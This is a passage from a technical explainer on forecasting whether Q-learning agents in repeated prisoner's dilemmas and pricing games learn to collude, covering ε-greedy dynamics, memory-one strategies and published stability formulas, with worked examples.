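If an action is played 1% of the time, its Q-value is updated in 1% of rounds without batching, 47% of batches of 64 rounds and almost 100% of batches of 1,000. Goll and colleagues report that Barfuss found good agreement with the old equation for batches of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 rounds, but not for smaller ones. Even those batches may be too small for agents close to full cooperation. The agent that defected once in 270,000 rounds would update $Q_D$ in only 0.4% of batches of 1,000.

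An analyst should check the Q-values as well as the cooperation rate before calling cooperation stable. During a metastable phase, the rate can look flat while a rarely updated Q-value slowly rises. The analyst can calculate that value's target from the payoffs and the other agent's current behaviour. If the target is higher than the value of the favoured action, the cooperation is temporary, and the formula above gives a rough estimate of how much longer it will last. A run would have to last several times longer than that to show the collapse reliably, which is often impossible at high discount factors.

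Q-learners with other exploration rules can take just as long to stop colluding. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, studied agents that take the action with the highest Q-value except for very rare random choices. They proved that in a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma, collusion between such agents always ends in the long run. But in their simulations of price competition, the time it took to end grew faster than exponentially with the discount factor. They also proved that collusion can't last, even without exploration, if the agents revise every Q-value each round.

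When a long enough run is impractical, the analyst can restart the agents with all Q-values near $T/(1-\gamma)$, keeping the gaps between them the same. If cooperation lasts when the Q-values start low but disappears when they start high, outdated estimates were probably sustaining it.

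## Checking for ε-greedy exploration

The replicator equation for Q-learners assumes Boltzmann exploration, which turns a small change in Q-values into a small change in behaviour. Many Q-learners use *ε-greedy exploration* instead. They take the action with the highest Q-value, except in a small fraction ε of rounds, when they pick an action at random. No replicator equation describes these agents. In a prisoner's dilemma they can cooperate in most rounds, even though defecting gives a higher reward whatever the other agent does.

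### Behaviour that jumps

With two actions, half of the random picks are the preferred action. An agent therefore plays its preferred action with probability $1-\varepsilon/2$ and the other with probability $\varepsilon/2$. At ε = 0.1, it cooperates 95% of the time while $Q_C$ is higher and 5% of the time while $Q_D$ is higher. If $Q_C$ is 3, a rise in $Q_D$ from 2.5 to 2.99 doesn't affect behaviour, but a further rise to 3.01 cuts cooperation from 95% to 5%.

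The replicator equation uses the payoffs and an agent's current action probabilities to calculate how those probabilities change. This can't work for an ε-greedy agent, because one that cooperates 95% of the time may be one round or thousands of rounds away from switching to mostly defecting. The forecaster has to follow the agent's Q-values instead.

Banchio and Mantegazza, in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, derived equations for the Q-values in the limit of small steps. The equations are simplest for two agents that start with the same Q-values as each other. While $Q_C$ exceeds $Q_D$, each agent follows

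$$\dot{Q}_C = \alpha\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\Big)\big[u_C+\gamma Q_C-Q_C\big], \qquad \dot{Q}_D = \alpha\,\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\big[u_D+\gamma Q_C-Q_D\big],$$

where $u_C$ and $u_D$ are the average rewards against a partner that mostly cooperates. When $Q_D$ is higher, the factors $1-\varepsilon/2$ and $\varepsilon/2$ swap places, $\gamma Q_D$ replaces $\gamma Q_C$, and the average rewards are those against a partner that mostly defects.

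These two sets of equations meet on the line where $Q_C = Q_D$. On part of that line, both sets push the Q-values back towards it, because $Q_D$ catches up while the agents cooperate and drops back while they defect. The Q-values therefore *slide* along the line. Banchio and Mantegazza calculate this motion with Filippov's method, which mixes the two sets of equations in the proportion that keeps $Q_C$ and $Q_D$ equal. The same proportion gives the share of time that the agents spend preferring each action. The Q-values can stop sliding at a point on the line, which Banchio and Mantegazza call a *pseudo-steady state*. With steps of a realistic size, the agents keep switching between cooperation and defection around this point rather than settling at it.

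### Cooperation in a family of prisoner's dilemmas

Banchio and Mantegazza tested this on an investment game. Two players each have 2 dollars and decide whether to put them into a shared pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor $g$ between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally, whether or not they contributed. Contributing counts as cooperating, so the payoffs are $T = 2+g$, $R = 2g$, $P = 2$ and $S = g$. Defecting pays $2-g$ more whatever the other player does, so a larger $g$ reduces the incentive to defect.

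They simulated the game 100 times for each of several values of $g$, with ε = 0.1, a step size of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.9. All Q-values started above the maximum possible discounted return. At low values of $g$, the agents learned to defect. At high values, they mostly cooperated, with short, irregular spells of defection that recurred until the end of the 100,000 rounds.

For agents with matching Q-values, the small-step equations have a cooperative pseudo-steady state when

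$$\varepsilon < 1-\sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}.$$

At ε = 0.1, this requires $g$ to be above about 1.1. The table applies their formulas to a few cases.

| $g$ | Extra reward for defecting | Exploration rate at which cooperation disappears | Share of time preferring cooperation at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.9 | 10% | none |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 18% | 86% |
| 1.4 | 0.6 | 35% | 95% |
| 1.6 | 0.4 | 50% | 98% |
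| 1.8 | 0.2 | 67% | 99% |

Banchio and Mantegazza found that these shares roughly matched their simulations. The discrepancies came from small differences between the two agents, which the formula leaves out.

They also extended the analysis to other symmetric prisoner's dilemmas, including the standard one. With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and ε = 0.1, solving the equations gives a pseudo-steady state in which the agents prefer cooperation 94% of the time. Counting random picks, the agents cooperate in about 90% of rounds and earn 2.84 points a round. If they settled on defection, they would cooperate in 5% of rounds and earn 1.15.

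### One cycle of spontaneous coupling

Banchio and Mantegazza call the mechanism behind this cooperation *spontaneous coupling*. In an example with $g = 1.8$ and their other settings, the payoffs are 3.8, 3.6, 2 and 1.8. Suppose both agents currently prefer to cooperate, and A randomly picks defection in round 1. The table gives the Q-values after each round.

| Round | A plays | B plays | A's $Q_C$ | A's $Q_D$ | B's $Q_C$ | B's $Q_D$ |
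|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 35.000 | 34.990 | 35.000 | 34.900 |
| 1 | defect | cooperate | 35.000 | 35.006 | 34.915 | 34.900 |
| 2 | defect | cooperate | 35.000 | 35.020 | 34.830 | 34.900 |
| 3 | defect | defect | 35.000 | 34.945 | 34.830 | 34.826 |

In round 1, A's defection earns 3.8, which lifts its $Q_D$ just above its $Q_C$. A therefore defects again in round 2, this time as its greedy choice. B's low payoffs from cooperating in both rounds bring its $Q_C$ below its $Q_D$, so B defects in round 3. Both agents defect in that round and earn only 2 each, which lowers their $Q_D$ and leaves their $Q_C$ unchanged. Each agent's $Q_C$ is now higher than its $Q_D$, so both go back to cooperating in round 4.

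The agents explore independently, but their Q-values move together because each one's rewards depend on what both do. A stops defecting before it learns what it would earn by cooperating with a defector. It is comparing a $Q_C$ that still reflects rewards from mutual cooperation, the best outcome for a cooperator, with a $Q_D$ that has just been updated with the reward from mutual defection, the worst outcome for a defector.

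The difference in update speeds also explains why the agents spend so much time cooperating. At the pseudo-steady state for $g = 1.8$, $Q_D$ gains about $0.009\alpha$ per round on $Q_C$ while both agents prefer cooperating, and loses about $1.27\alpha$ per round while both prefer defecting. The loss is roughly 134 times as fast as the gain, so the agents spend about 134 rounds preferring cooperation for every round preferring defection.

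### Starting points

Agents can also settle on steady defection, even when the cooperative pseudo-steady state exists. In the standard game with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.8, if all four Q-values start at the same level above about 6.3, the small-step equations lead to cooperation. If they all start at the same level below that, the outcome depends on which action's Q-value first gets slightly ahead.

This undermines the previous section's test of restarting the agents with Q-values near $T/(1-\gamma)$. Here that level is 25, well within the range of starting values that lead to cooperation. Banchio and Mantegazza's simulations started from high Q-values and still produced cooperation.

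If the two agents start with different Q-values, the equations become chaotic. In one calculation, a tiny difference between two starting points grew by 20 orders of magnitude, so nobody could predict in which round the agents would switch. But in another, $Q_C$ and $Q_D$ were nearly equal for both agents over 90% of the time, as in the matched case. The share of time spent cooperating is therefore easier to forecast than the timing of the switches.

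### Updating both values at the same speed

Spontaneous coupling disappears if an agent's Q-values all change at the same average speed. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that, in the small-step limit, such an agent learns its dominant action in any game where it has one, even if the other agents use different algorithms.

In the standard game the reason is simple. Let $D = Q_C - Q_D$, and let both values change at speed $\kappa$. The discounted future is the same for both actions and cancels, which leaves

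$$\dot{D} = \kappa\,\big[(u_C-u_D)-D\big].$$

The difference $u_C - u_D$ is between −2 and −1 whatever the other agent does, so any lead for cooperation must shrink and turn negative. With $\kappa = 0.05$, a lead of 2 points lasts at most about 22 rounds.

Replicator dynamics correctly predict that these agents end up in mutual defection, apart from occasional random cooperation. However, cooperation drops from 95% to 5% in one jump, not gradually as the dynamics predict.

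As under Boltzmann exploration, the two features to look for in the code are updates to every action's value and larger steps for rarer actions. At ε = 0.1, the step for the action the agent currently disfavours should be 19 times as large as the step for the one it favours. If the code has neither feature, the agents are vulnerable to spontaneous coupling. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) also traces collusion between Q-learners to updating only the action played.

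The information that agents receive can matter as much as their code. Banchio and Mantegazza simulated two advertisers that chose which of three search keywords to bid on. Bidding on all three was the dominant choice, but in 18 of 50 runs each learned not to bid on the other's brand name. This raised their expected payoff per round from 0.3 to 0.6. An auction platform can prevent such arrangements by telling each bidder what its other options would have earned. Google's display-advertising auctions already report the minimum bid that would have won.

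### Rare exploration and the return of defection

Banchio and Mantegazza's equations hold the exploration rate fixed and let the step size shrink. Xu and Zhao's proof that collusion eventually ends instead holds the step size fixed and lets the exploration rate shrink toward zero. The proof uses *stochastic stability*. A state is stochastically stable if the share of time the agents spend there in the long run does not shrink to zero as the exploration rate does.

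In the standard game with a discount factor of 0.8, the only such state has $Q_D = 5$ and $Q_C = 4$ for both agents. If one agent experiments with cooperation, it earns 0 now plus a discounted future value of 4. This total equals its current $Q_C$, so its estimates don't change. The other agent earns 5, which only raises its $Q_D$. The agents can leave this state only if both experiment in the same round. But a series of single experiments, however far apart, can move a cooperating pair to mutual defection.

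How much this matters depends on ε. When both agents prefer defecting and ε = 0.00001, they both cooperate by chance in about one of every 40 billion rounds. At ε = 0.1, they do so in about one of every 400, which gives them many chances to return to cooperation.

Xu and Zhao also simulated the investment game and found three places where Banchio and Mantegazza's forecasts fail:

- Less exploration should make cooperation easier. With a step size of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.99, cutting ε from 0.1 to 0.00001 instead meant that cooperation appeared only from about $g = 1.6$.
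- The discount factor shouldn't matter. At ε = 0.1, lowering it from 0.99 to 0.01 reduced cooperation substantially for $g$ up to 1.6.
- Smaller steps should bring the agents closer to the forecast. At ε = 0.00001, cutting the step size to 0.005 moved them further away, and cooperation appeared only from about $g = 1.8$.

They attribute the discrepancy to the assumption that agents have matching Q-values. In the small-step equations, agents that start out identical stay identical. Real agents' Q-values diverge because the agents explore at different times, and once the difference is large enough to lead them into mutual defection, they rarely leave it.

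Even so, cooperation can last a very long time. In the runs with the smaller step size, Xu and Zhao measured cooperation over the last fifth of 10 billion rounds. When they ran agents with these settings until they converged, the agents ended up defecting even at $g = 1.87$, where defecting yields a payoff only about 7% higher than cooperating.

The form of exploration matters too. Dolgopolov (2024), in *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, studied memoryless Q-learners in the same limit of vanishing exploration, but with a discount factor of zero. He derived a formula for whether they learn to cooperate or defect, given the step size and the payoffs. An earlier version, Dolgopolov (2021), allows the agents to differ in step size and in how they experiment. According to Xu and Zhao, his analysis shows that mutual cooperation can be stochastically stable under Boltzmann exploration.

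This is because a Boltzmann learner rarely tries an action with a much lower Q-value. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the temperature is 0.1. An agent with $Q_C = 3$ and $Q_D = 1$ defects about twice in a billion rounds. Two agents with $Q_D = 1$ and $Q_C = 0$ each cooperate about once in 22,000 rounds, so both cooperate in the same round about twice in a billion rounds. Under ε-greedy exploration, a single experiment is always far more likely than two at once, which favours defection. In this example the two are similarly likely, so defection loses that advantage.

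### Getting back to cooperation

*Q-learning with biased policy rules* (Compte, 2023) describes the case between these extremes, where steps and exploration are both of ordinary size. Memoryless agents alternate between phases with high and low Q-values. In the high phases, they switch between joint cooperation and disorganised play, in which one or both defect. The disorganised play realigns the agents' Q-values, so they can return to cooperation together. If it goes on too long, the agents fall into a low phase of mostly mutual defection, which they can leave only by experimenting at the same time.

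Compte points out that such a recovery is impossible in Banchio and Mantegazza's limit, where agents act at separate random times and get instant feedback, so they never experiment together. A forecast based on that limit can therefore underestimate the chance that agents that start out defecting will recover. Random variation in rewards makes recovery harder, especially if it affects each agent separately.

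He also considers agents that add a fixed bonus to one action's Q-value before choosing. Each agent picks the bonus that earns it the most in the long run, as a firm might by testing several versions of its software. In his simulations, the agents often chose a bonus for cooperation, because it made the low phases rarer and shorter. An analyst should therefore check whether the code simply selects the action with the highest Q-value or adjusts the Q-values first.

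Wunder, Littman and Babes had already tried to derive small-step equations for ε-greedy agents in *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with epsilon-greedy Exploration* (2010). Banchio and Mantegazza credit them with examining the jump where the Q-values cross, but note that they then relied on simulations. Banchio and Mantegazza add that the 2010 equations are inconsistent with those Gomes and Kowalczyk published in 2009.

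Despite their different limits, Banchio and Mantegazza, Compte, and Xu and Zhao all find that memoryless agents can cooperate for long periods in a game where defection is dominant. They disagree mainly about how long the cooperation lasts. For a real system, the forecaster should simulate the agents with their actual step size, exploration rate and discount factor. The simulations should start from both high and low Q-values, with slightly different values for the two agents.

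### Cooperation without punishment

Agents that keep exploring never settle permanently, so the forecast should be the share of rounds in which an agent cooperates over a stated period. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) use this measure for agents that remember one round in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, and point out that the harm from collusive prices depends on how long firms charge them. In the standard game at ε = 0.1, the share could range from 5%, if the agents settle on defection, to about 90%, if they stay coupled.

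Agents can produce a high share without having learned to punish defectors. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that ε-greedy agents with memory can learn one strategy that makes cooperation depend on the last round, but the agents in this section can't tell who defected or when. In the example above, B defected in round 3 only because its own rewards from cooperating had fallen. The sequence looks like a brief retaliation followed by forgiveness, and an auditor who reads it that way might try to stop the collusion by hiding each agent's actions from the other. This would have no effect, because these agents never used that information.

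## Forecasting for agents that remember the last round

An agent that remembers the last round can answer a defection with a defection, so the forecaster has to work with whole strategies instead of single actions, as in the tit-for-tat example. For ε-greedy Q-learners, a formula based on Q-values predicts fairly well whether the agents will spend most of their time in mutual defection. With the standard payoffs, it predicts defection at every discount factor.

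### Sixteen strategies

A *memory-one strategy* gives an action for each of the four possible outcomes of the last round. There are 16 such strategies, so two agents can form 256 pairs of them. Norman's firms chose their pricing rules from the same 16.

A Q-learner with this memory keeps eight Q-values, one for each action after each outcome. If the last outcome was $s$, the agent plays $a$, earns $r$ and sees the new outcome $s'$, it makes the update

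$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big],$$

where $\delta$ is the discount factor. The action with the higher Q-value after each outcome gives the agent's current strategy, apart from random exploration.

Meylahn and Schäfer cite earlier proofs that only three of the 16 strategies can be an equilibrium when both agents use the same one. The table shows the action each of the three prescribes after every outcome. Outcomes are written with the agent's own last action first.

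| | C, C | C, D | D, C | D, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | D | D | D | D |
| **Grim trigger** | C | D | D | D |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | C | D | D | C |

*Win-stay, lose-shift*, also called *Pavlov*, repeats its last action after a high payoff (T or R) and switches after a low one (P or S). If one such agent cooperates while the other defects, both defect in the next round and then both cooperate again.

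Tit-for-tat isn't on the list, although it spread from a share of 1/7 in the earlier two-strategy example. A tit-for-tat partner reacts only to the agent's last action, so the agent's best reply doesn't depend on what the partner did in that round. But tit-for-tat cooperates if the partner cooperated and defects if the partner defected, so it is not the best reply to itself after every outcome.

### When cooperation is an equilibrium

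Always defect is an equilibrium in every prisoner's dilemma, but the other two need a high enough discount factor. Suppose two win-stay, lose-shift agents are cooperating and one defects. It earns T instead of R in that round and P instead of R in the next, and then both return to cooperation. Without exploration, defecting therefore fails to pay if

$$\delta > \frac{T-R}{R-P}.$$

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who defects once against win-stay, lose-shift gains 2 points immediately and loses 2 in the next round. Any discounting makes the defection worthwhile, so win-stay, lose-shift is never an equilibrium in the standard game. Grim trigger punishes defection forever, so it is an equilibrium whenever the discount factor $\delta > (T-R)/(T-P)$, which is 0.5 here.

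However, grim-trigger agents rarely cooperate with each other when they explore. At ε = 0.1, each agent takes its less preferred action in 5% of rounds. Two grim-trigger agents have a 9.75% chance per round of leaving mutual cooperation, but only a 0.25% chance of returning, because both must cooperate by chance in the same round. In the long run, they both cooperate in only 2.5% of rounds, compared with 82% for two win-stay, lose-shift agents. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023) therefore treats win-stay, lose-shift as the only robustly cooperative equilibrium.

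A replicator equation over single actions can't represent these equilibria. Two always-cooperators cooperate with probability 1, and so do two grim-trigger agents that have never defected, so the equation gives both pairs the same forecast once a little defection appears. But a defector would exploit the always-cooperators indefinitely and the grim-trigger agents for only one round.

### A path out of mutual defection

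Even if a cooperative equilibrium exists, the agents have to reach it. In *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues prove that Q-learners can do so when they start from a strategy of always defecting. Their agents learn by *self-play*, in which both players use the same Q-values, so the agent plays against itself.

The path goes through *lose-shift*, a strategy that cooperates only after mutual defection. It is easiest to follow in the investment game with payoffs 3.8, 3.6, 2 and 1.8, a discount factor of 0.6, a step size of 0.1 and no exploration. Suppose the agents start just after a round of mutual defection, where they value defecting at 6.4 and cooperating at 6. After mutual cooperation, they value defecting at 7.5 and cooperating at 7.

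| Rounds | What both agents do | The change that ends the phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | Defect | After mutual defection, the value of defecting falls below 6 |
| 10–17 | Alternate between cooperating and defecting | After mutual cooperation, the value of defecting falls below 7 |
| 18 onwards | Cooperate | None |

In the first phase, defecting turns out worse than the agents expected, because steady mutual defection is worth only $2/(1-0.6) = 5$. They switch to cooperating after mutual defection, because they haven't tried it and its Q-value is still 6. But they still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between the two. Defecting after mutual cooperation is worth 6.5 if the alternation continues, so its Q-value falls from 7.5 towards 6.5. Once it drops below 7, the agents keep cooperating.

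The starting values have to be high, but not arbitrarily so. In this game the proof requires the value of cooperating to lie between 5 and 6.5 after mutual defection, and between 6.5 and 9 after mutual cooperation. If the first value were below 5, the agents would never stop defecting. If the second were below 6.5, they could go on alternating forever. (The value of defecting after mutual defection must also start below the value of cooperating after mutual cooperation.)

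Bertrand and colleagues prove that agents that explore and have suitable starting values reach either lose-shift or win-stay, lose-shift with high probability if the step size $\alpha$ and exploration rate are small enough. This takes time proportional to $1/\alpha$. In their simulations of 2,000 rounds, small steps and little exploration usually produced cooperation.

They also tested deep Q-learning, in which a neural network replaces the table of Q-values. A small network first played against a random opponent, which taught it to always defect, and then played against itself while its exploration rate fell from 1/2 to 1/100. In the five runs shown, the agents reached win-stay, lose-shift after about 6,000 iterations. Unlike the table-based agents, they began by cooperating after rounds in which only one player had defected.

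The restriction to self-play seriously limits the proof's use in forecasting, because the proof relies on the agents sharing Q-values. When agents learn separately, their Q-values soon diverge, so the agents don't move from one strategy to the next together.

### Cooperation that the averaged equations underestimate

Barfuss and Meylahn studied two agents with separate Q-values that learned by Expected SARSA. This algorithm is similar to Q-learning, but it values the next round by averaging over the actions the agent might take, including exploratory ones, instead of assuming it will take the best one. They first replaced the agents' random experience with its average, as the replicator equation does, and ran this averaged model from 250 random sets of Q-values. With a discount factor of 0.99, at most 40% to 50% of the starts led to win-stay, lose-shift, and only when the step size and exploration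 rate were both below about 0.1.

They then put the randomness back by having agents play batches of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds between updates, so each update used a large but finite sample. Over 80% of 1,000 pairs ended up in win-stay, lose-shift, about twice the share in the averaged model. In further simulations, the share came close to 100% for many combinations of batch size, step size and exploration rate. The averaged equations would therefore have greatly underestimated cooperation, although memoryless Boltzmann learners had followed such equations closely with batches of this size.

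Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that win-stay, lose-shift withstands random variation better than the other two equilibria, always defect and grim trigger. In their simulations, the shares of those two rose and then fell, while the share of win-stay, lose-shift kept growing. This would happen if chance moved agents out of every equilibrium, but least often out of win-stay, lose-shift. They did not prove this, and they leave a formal treatment of the fluctuations to later work.

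The cooperation also takes time to develop. Pairs that updated in batches needed on the order of 100,000 rounds, and pairs that updated after every round needed about a million. A short test can therefore show mostly defection in agents that would later cooperate. The exploration rate also matters, since a rate of 0.3 led to little cooperation and a very low rate slowed learning.

### A forecast of time shares

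Meylahn and Schäfer forecast the share of time that two ε-greedy Q-learners with a constant exploration rate and step size spend in each pair of strategies. They express stability as a formula based on how easily random variation can push the agents out of an equilibrium.

An agent changes its strategy when two of its Q-values swap order. The larger the gap between them, the less likely a run of unusual rewards is to reverse it. Meylahn and Schäfer take the smallest gap in each equilibrium as a measure of its stability. For always defect, the gap is the same after every outcome:

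$$g_{AD} = \Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\Big)(P-S)+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}(T-R).$$

This is the average amount that an agent gains by defecting on a partner that nearly always defects. For win-stay, lose-shift, the gap is smallest after mutual cooperation or mutual defection:

$$g_{WSLS} = \delta(1-\varepsilon)\Big[\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\Big)(R-P)-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}(T-S)\Big]-\Big[\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\Big)(T-R)+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}(P-S)\Big].$$

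The first part is the future benefit of keeping in step with the partner, and the second is the immediate gain from defecting. (Meylahn and Schäfer multiply all rewards by $1-\delta$, which scales both gaps equally.) Setting the two gaps equal gives the critical discount factor

$$\delta_c = \frac{2(T+P-R-S)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,[\,2(R-P)+\varepsilon(P+S-R-T)\,]}.$$

Win-stay, lose-shift has the larger gap above $\delta_c$, and the forecast is that agents will spend most of their time playing cooperative strategies. Below $\delta_c$, the forecast is defection. The step size doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects how long the agents take to reach their long-run time shares.

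### Two worked cases

If the payoffs T, R, P and S are 1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0, and ε is 0.1, the numerator is $2 \times 0.3 = 0.6$ and the denominator is $0.9 \times (1.4 - 0.17) = 1.107$, so $\delta_c$ is about 0.54. The gaps at several discount factors show what happens above and below $\delta_c$.

| Discount factor | Gap for always defect | Gap for win-stay, lose-shift | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
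| 0.3 | 0.105 | Negative, so not an equilibrium | Defection |
| 0.4 | 0.105 | 0.026 | Defection |
| 0.54 | 0.105 | 0.105 | Boundary |
| 0.8 | 0.105 | 0.248 | Cooperation |

At a discount factor of 0.4, cooperation is an equilibrium but a fragile one, so an analyst who checked only for equilibria would miss the forecast of defection. More exploration raises the minimum discount factor for a forecast of cooperation. That minimum is about 0.71 at an exploration rate of ε = 0.2, and above ε = 0.31 no discount factor is high enough.

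For the standard payoffs, rescaled to 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, the numerator is 1.2 and the denominator is $0.9 \times (0.8-0.14) = 0.594$, so $\delta_c$ is about 2.02. A discount factor can't exceed 1, so the forecast is defection however much the agents value future payoffs. Reducing exploration doesn't change the forecast, because $\delta_c$ is still 1.5 when ε is close to zero.

Memoryless agents with the same payoffs and exploration rate could cooperate in about 90% of rounds through spontaneous coupling. Giving agents a memory can therefore change the forecast from cooperation to defection, even though memory makes punishment possible.

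### How well the formula did

Meylahn and Schäfer tested the formula on 13,680 combinations of payoffs, discount factor, step size and exploration rate. They fixed T at 1 and S at 0, and varied R from 0.525 to 0.975, P from 0.025 to 0.5 and the discount factor from 0.55 to 0.85. The step size and exploration rate were each 0.1, 0.15 or 0.2. They ran each combination from ten sets of initial Q-values, including very high values, very low values and the values for each of the three equilibria. Each run lasted 200 million rounds.

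They scored the forecasts with the *macro F1 score*, which runs from 0 to 1. For one class of outcome, such as cooperation, *precision* is the share of forecasts of cooperation that were right, and *recall* is the share of cooperative cases that the formula forecast. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

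The macro score averages the F1 scores for cooperation and defection. Suppose 60 of 100 cases end in defection and 40 in cooperation, and the formula correctly predicts 55 of the defections and 36 of the cooperations. The F1 scores are 0.92 for defection and 0.89 for cooperation, and the macro score is 0.91. Forecasting defection every time would score 0.375, and no constant forecast can score above 0.5.

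Meylahn and Schäfer report macro scores of 0.85 to 0.95. The score depends heavily on what counts as a cooperative outcome, though.

| An outcome counts as cooperative if | Macro F1 score |
|---|---|
| Cooperative strategies take up over half the time spent in the five strategy pairs tracked | About 0.91 to 0.92 |
| Both agents defect in under half of rounds | About 0.95 |
| Both agents cooperate in at least half of rounds | 0.6 to 0.7 |
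| Both agents cooperate over half as often as a win-stay, lose-shift pair would | 0.7 to 0.9 |

The first definition is generous because it counts lose-shift as cooperative. Two lose-shift agents alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they defect together about half the time. Near the boundary, and where the formula predicts cooperation, there are also many rounds in which only one agent defects. Meylahn and Schäfer conclude that the formula identifies where mutual defection stops dominating, but is much less reliable for predicting full cooperation.

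The formula also fits a result of Bertrand and colleagues, who found no cooperation when agents took their less preferred action 20% of the time. They attribute this to win-stay, lose-shift no longer being an equilibrium, but their own formula for the Q-values implies that it is still an equilibrium at that rate, though a weak one. The 20% rate corresponds to an exploration rate of 0.4 in Meylahn and Schäfer's notation, which gives a $\delta_c$ of 0.76, above the 0.6 that the agents used. The match is only suggestive, because the agents learned by self-play and the runs were short.

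### Where the formula becomes unreliable

Slow learners are the main difficulty. With small steps and little exploration, the ten starts still led to different time shares after 200 million rounds, so the outcome depended on the starting Q-values as well as the formula. The macro score fell to 0.85 when the step size and exploration rate were both 0.05, and to 0.82 when both were 0.025. For agents that set one price per second, 200 million rounds would take over six years. Forecasters should therefore simulate slow learners from their actual starting values over the period that matters.

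High discount factors cause a similar problem because they make Q-values fluctuate more and keep agents in each equilibrium longer, which is why Meylahn and Schäfer stopped at 0.85. The scores declined as the discount factor approached that limit. The formula also ignores differences in the size of the fluctuations between equilibria, and it predicts a straight boundary between cooperation and defection across the values of R and P, while the real boundary is curved.

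The theory gives less support than the simulations do. Meylahn and Schäfer prove that, with small enough steps, the agents keep returning to every pair of strategies in which each strategy is a best reply to *some* strategy. They only conjecture that the time shares converge to the same values from every start. In the first worked case, with a discount factor of 0.8, the proof requires a step size below about 0.00000001, while the simulations used at least 0.1.

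### Using the replicator equation over strategies

The replicator equation can still help if its variables are shares of whole strategies. Schaefer used it to predict when ε-greedy Q-learners with one round of memory would learn cooperative strategies. He wrote the equation for grim trigger against always defect and added up the speed of change across each basin of attraction, so a wide, fast basin counted for more than a narrow, slow one.

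For the standard payoffs and a discount factor of 0.8, the equation is the earlier $\dot{x} = x(1-x)(7x-1)$. The total is about 0.42 on the cooperative side of the threshold and 0.0032 on the other, a ratio of about 133. In simulations covering 150,000 combinations of parameters, Schaefer found that cooperative strategies began to appear when this ratio reached

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,K(\alpha)\,\varepsilon,$$

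where $K(\alpha)$ is a correction that he fitted separately for each step size. His step sizes and exploration rates ran from 0.01 to 0.1, so they included slower learners than Meylahn and Schäfer's main test.

The fitted correction makes the rule hard to use on new agents. Across Schaefer's simulations, the critical ratio at a discount factor of 0.8 ranged from about 1.3 to 570, so a game with a ratio of 133 could be forecast to produce either cooperation or defection. The strategies that appeared were mostly win-stay-lose-shift, always cooperate and alternation, rather than the ones in the equation, and Schaefer's definition of cooperation excluded grim trigger. He doesn't derive the rule from theory. He used the equation as an index of how favourable a game is to cooperation, and it doesn't describe how the agents' behaviour changed.

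Other agents do follow an equation of this kind. Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024), in *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, study agents that remember a fixed number of rounds and adjust their probabilities of playing each possible strategy. Let $\pi_k$ be the probability of strategy $k$, and $V_k$ its total discounted payoff against the other agents' current strategies. The direction of change is

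$$\pi_k^{\,q}\left[V_k-\frac{\sum_j \pi_j^{\,q}V_j}{\sum_j \pi_j^{\,q}}\right].$$

When $q = 1$, the probabilities sum to 1 and this is the replicator equation. When $q = 0$, it is ordinary gradient ascent, in which an agent changes its probabilities in whatever direction raises its payoff fastest. The agents don't know the payoffs, so they estimate that direction from complete repeated games and take steps that shrink over time.

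Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that such agents can learn almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means more than P. With the standard payoffs, both agents could earn 3 a round by cooperating, or one could earn 3.8 and the other 1.8 by mixing mutual cooperation with rounds in which only the first defects. If the agents' discount factor is high enough and their memory long enough to support the arrangement as a strict equilibrium, they converge, with probability as close to 1 as desired, to behaviour that matches it in every situation that arises.

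The convergence is local, meaning that it holds only if the agents start close enough to the equilibrium and take small enough steps. Always defect is also a strict equilibrium, so agents that start near it can stay there. The theorem therefore shows that collusion can last once agents have nearly learned it, but not that they will find it from an arbitrary start. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues go further in their conclusion and call algorithmic collusion "an inherent feature of multi-agent reinforcement learning", but they leave the sizes of the basins of attraction to future work.

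For agents with one round of memory, the payoff table has 16 rows and 16 columns, so a forecaster can solve the replicator equation numerically from the agents' actual starting probabilities. Repeating the calculation from slightly different probabilities shows whether the start lies near the edge of a basin of attraction. The result applies to agents that adjust whole strategies and gradually stop making random choices. In the standard game, such agents can keep cooperating through grim trigger if the discount factor is above 0.5, whereas ε-greedy Q-learners would keep breaking that cooperation by exploring.

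## Checking whether payoffs change while the agents learn

The forecasts so far are based on payoffs that stay the same while the agents learn. If the agents themselves change the payoffs, for example by overfishing, the forecaster can build the change into the replicator equation. If someone outside the system changes the payoffs, the forecaster has to compare the speed of the change with the speed of learning.

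### Games with several states

A *stochastic game* has several states, each with its own payoff table. The current state and the agents' combined actions determine the probability of moving to another state. A fishery, for example, might have a healthy state and a depleted one, with overfishing leading from the first to the second. The agents see the current state, so each has separate action probabilities for every state.

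The current payoff table doesn't determine which action is better, because an action also affects which state comes next. The forecaster therefore replaces payoffs with long-run values. Let $u(s,a)$ be an agent's average reward for action $a$ in state $s$, given the others' current behaviour, and $T(s,a,s')$ the probability that state $s'$ follows. Then

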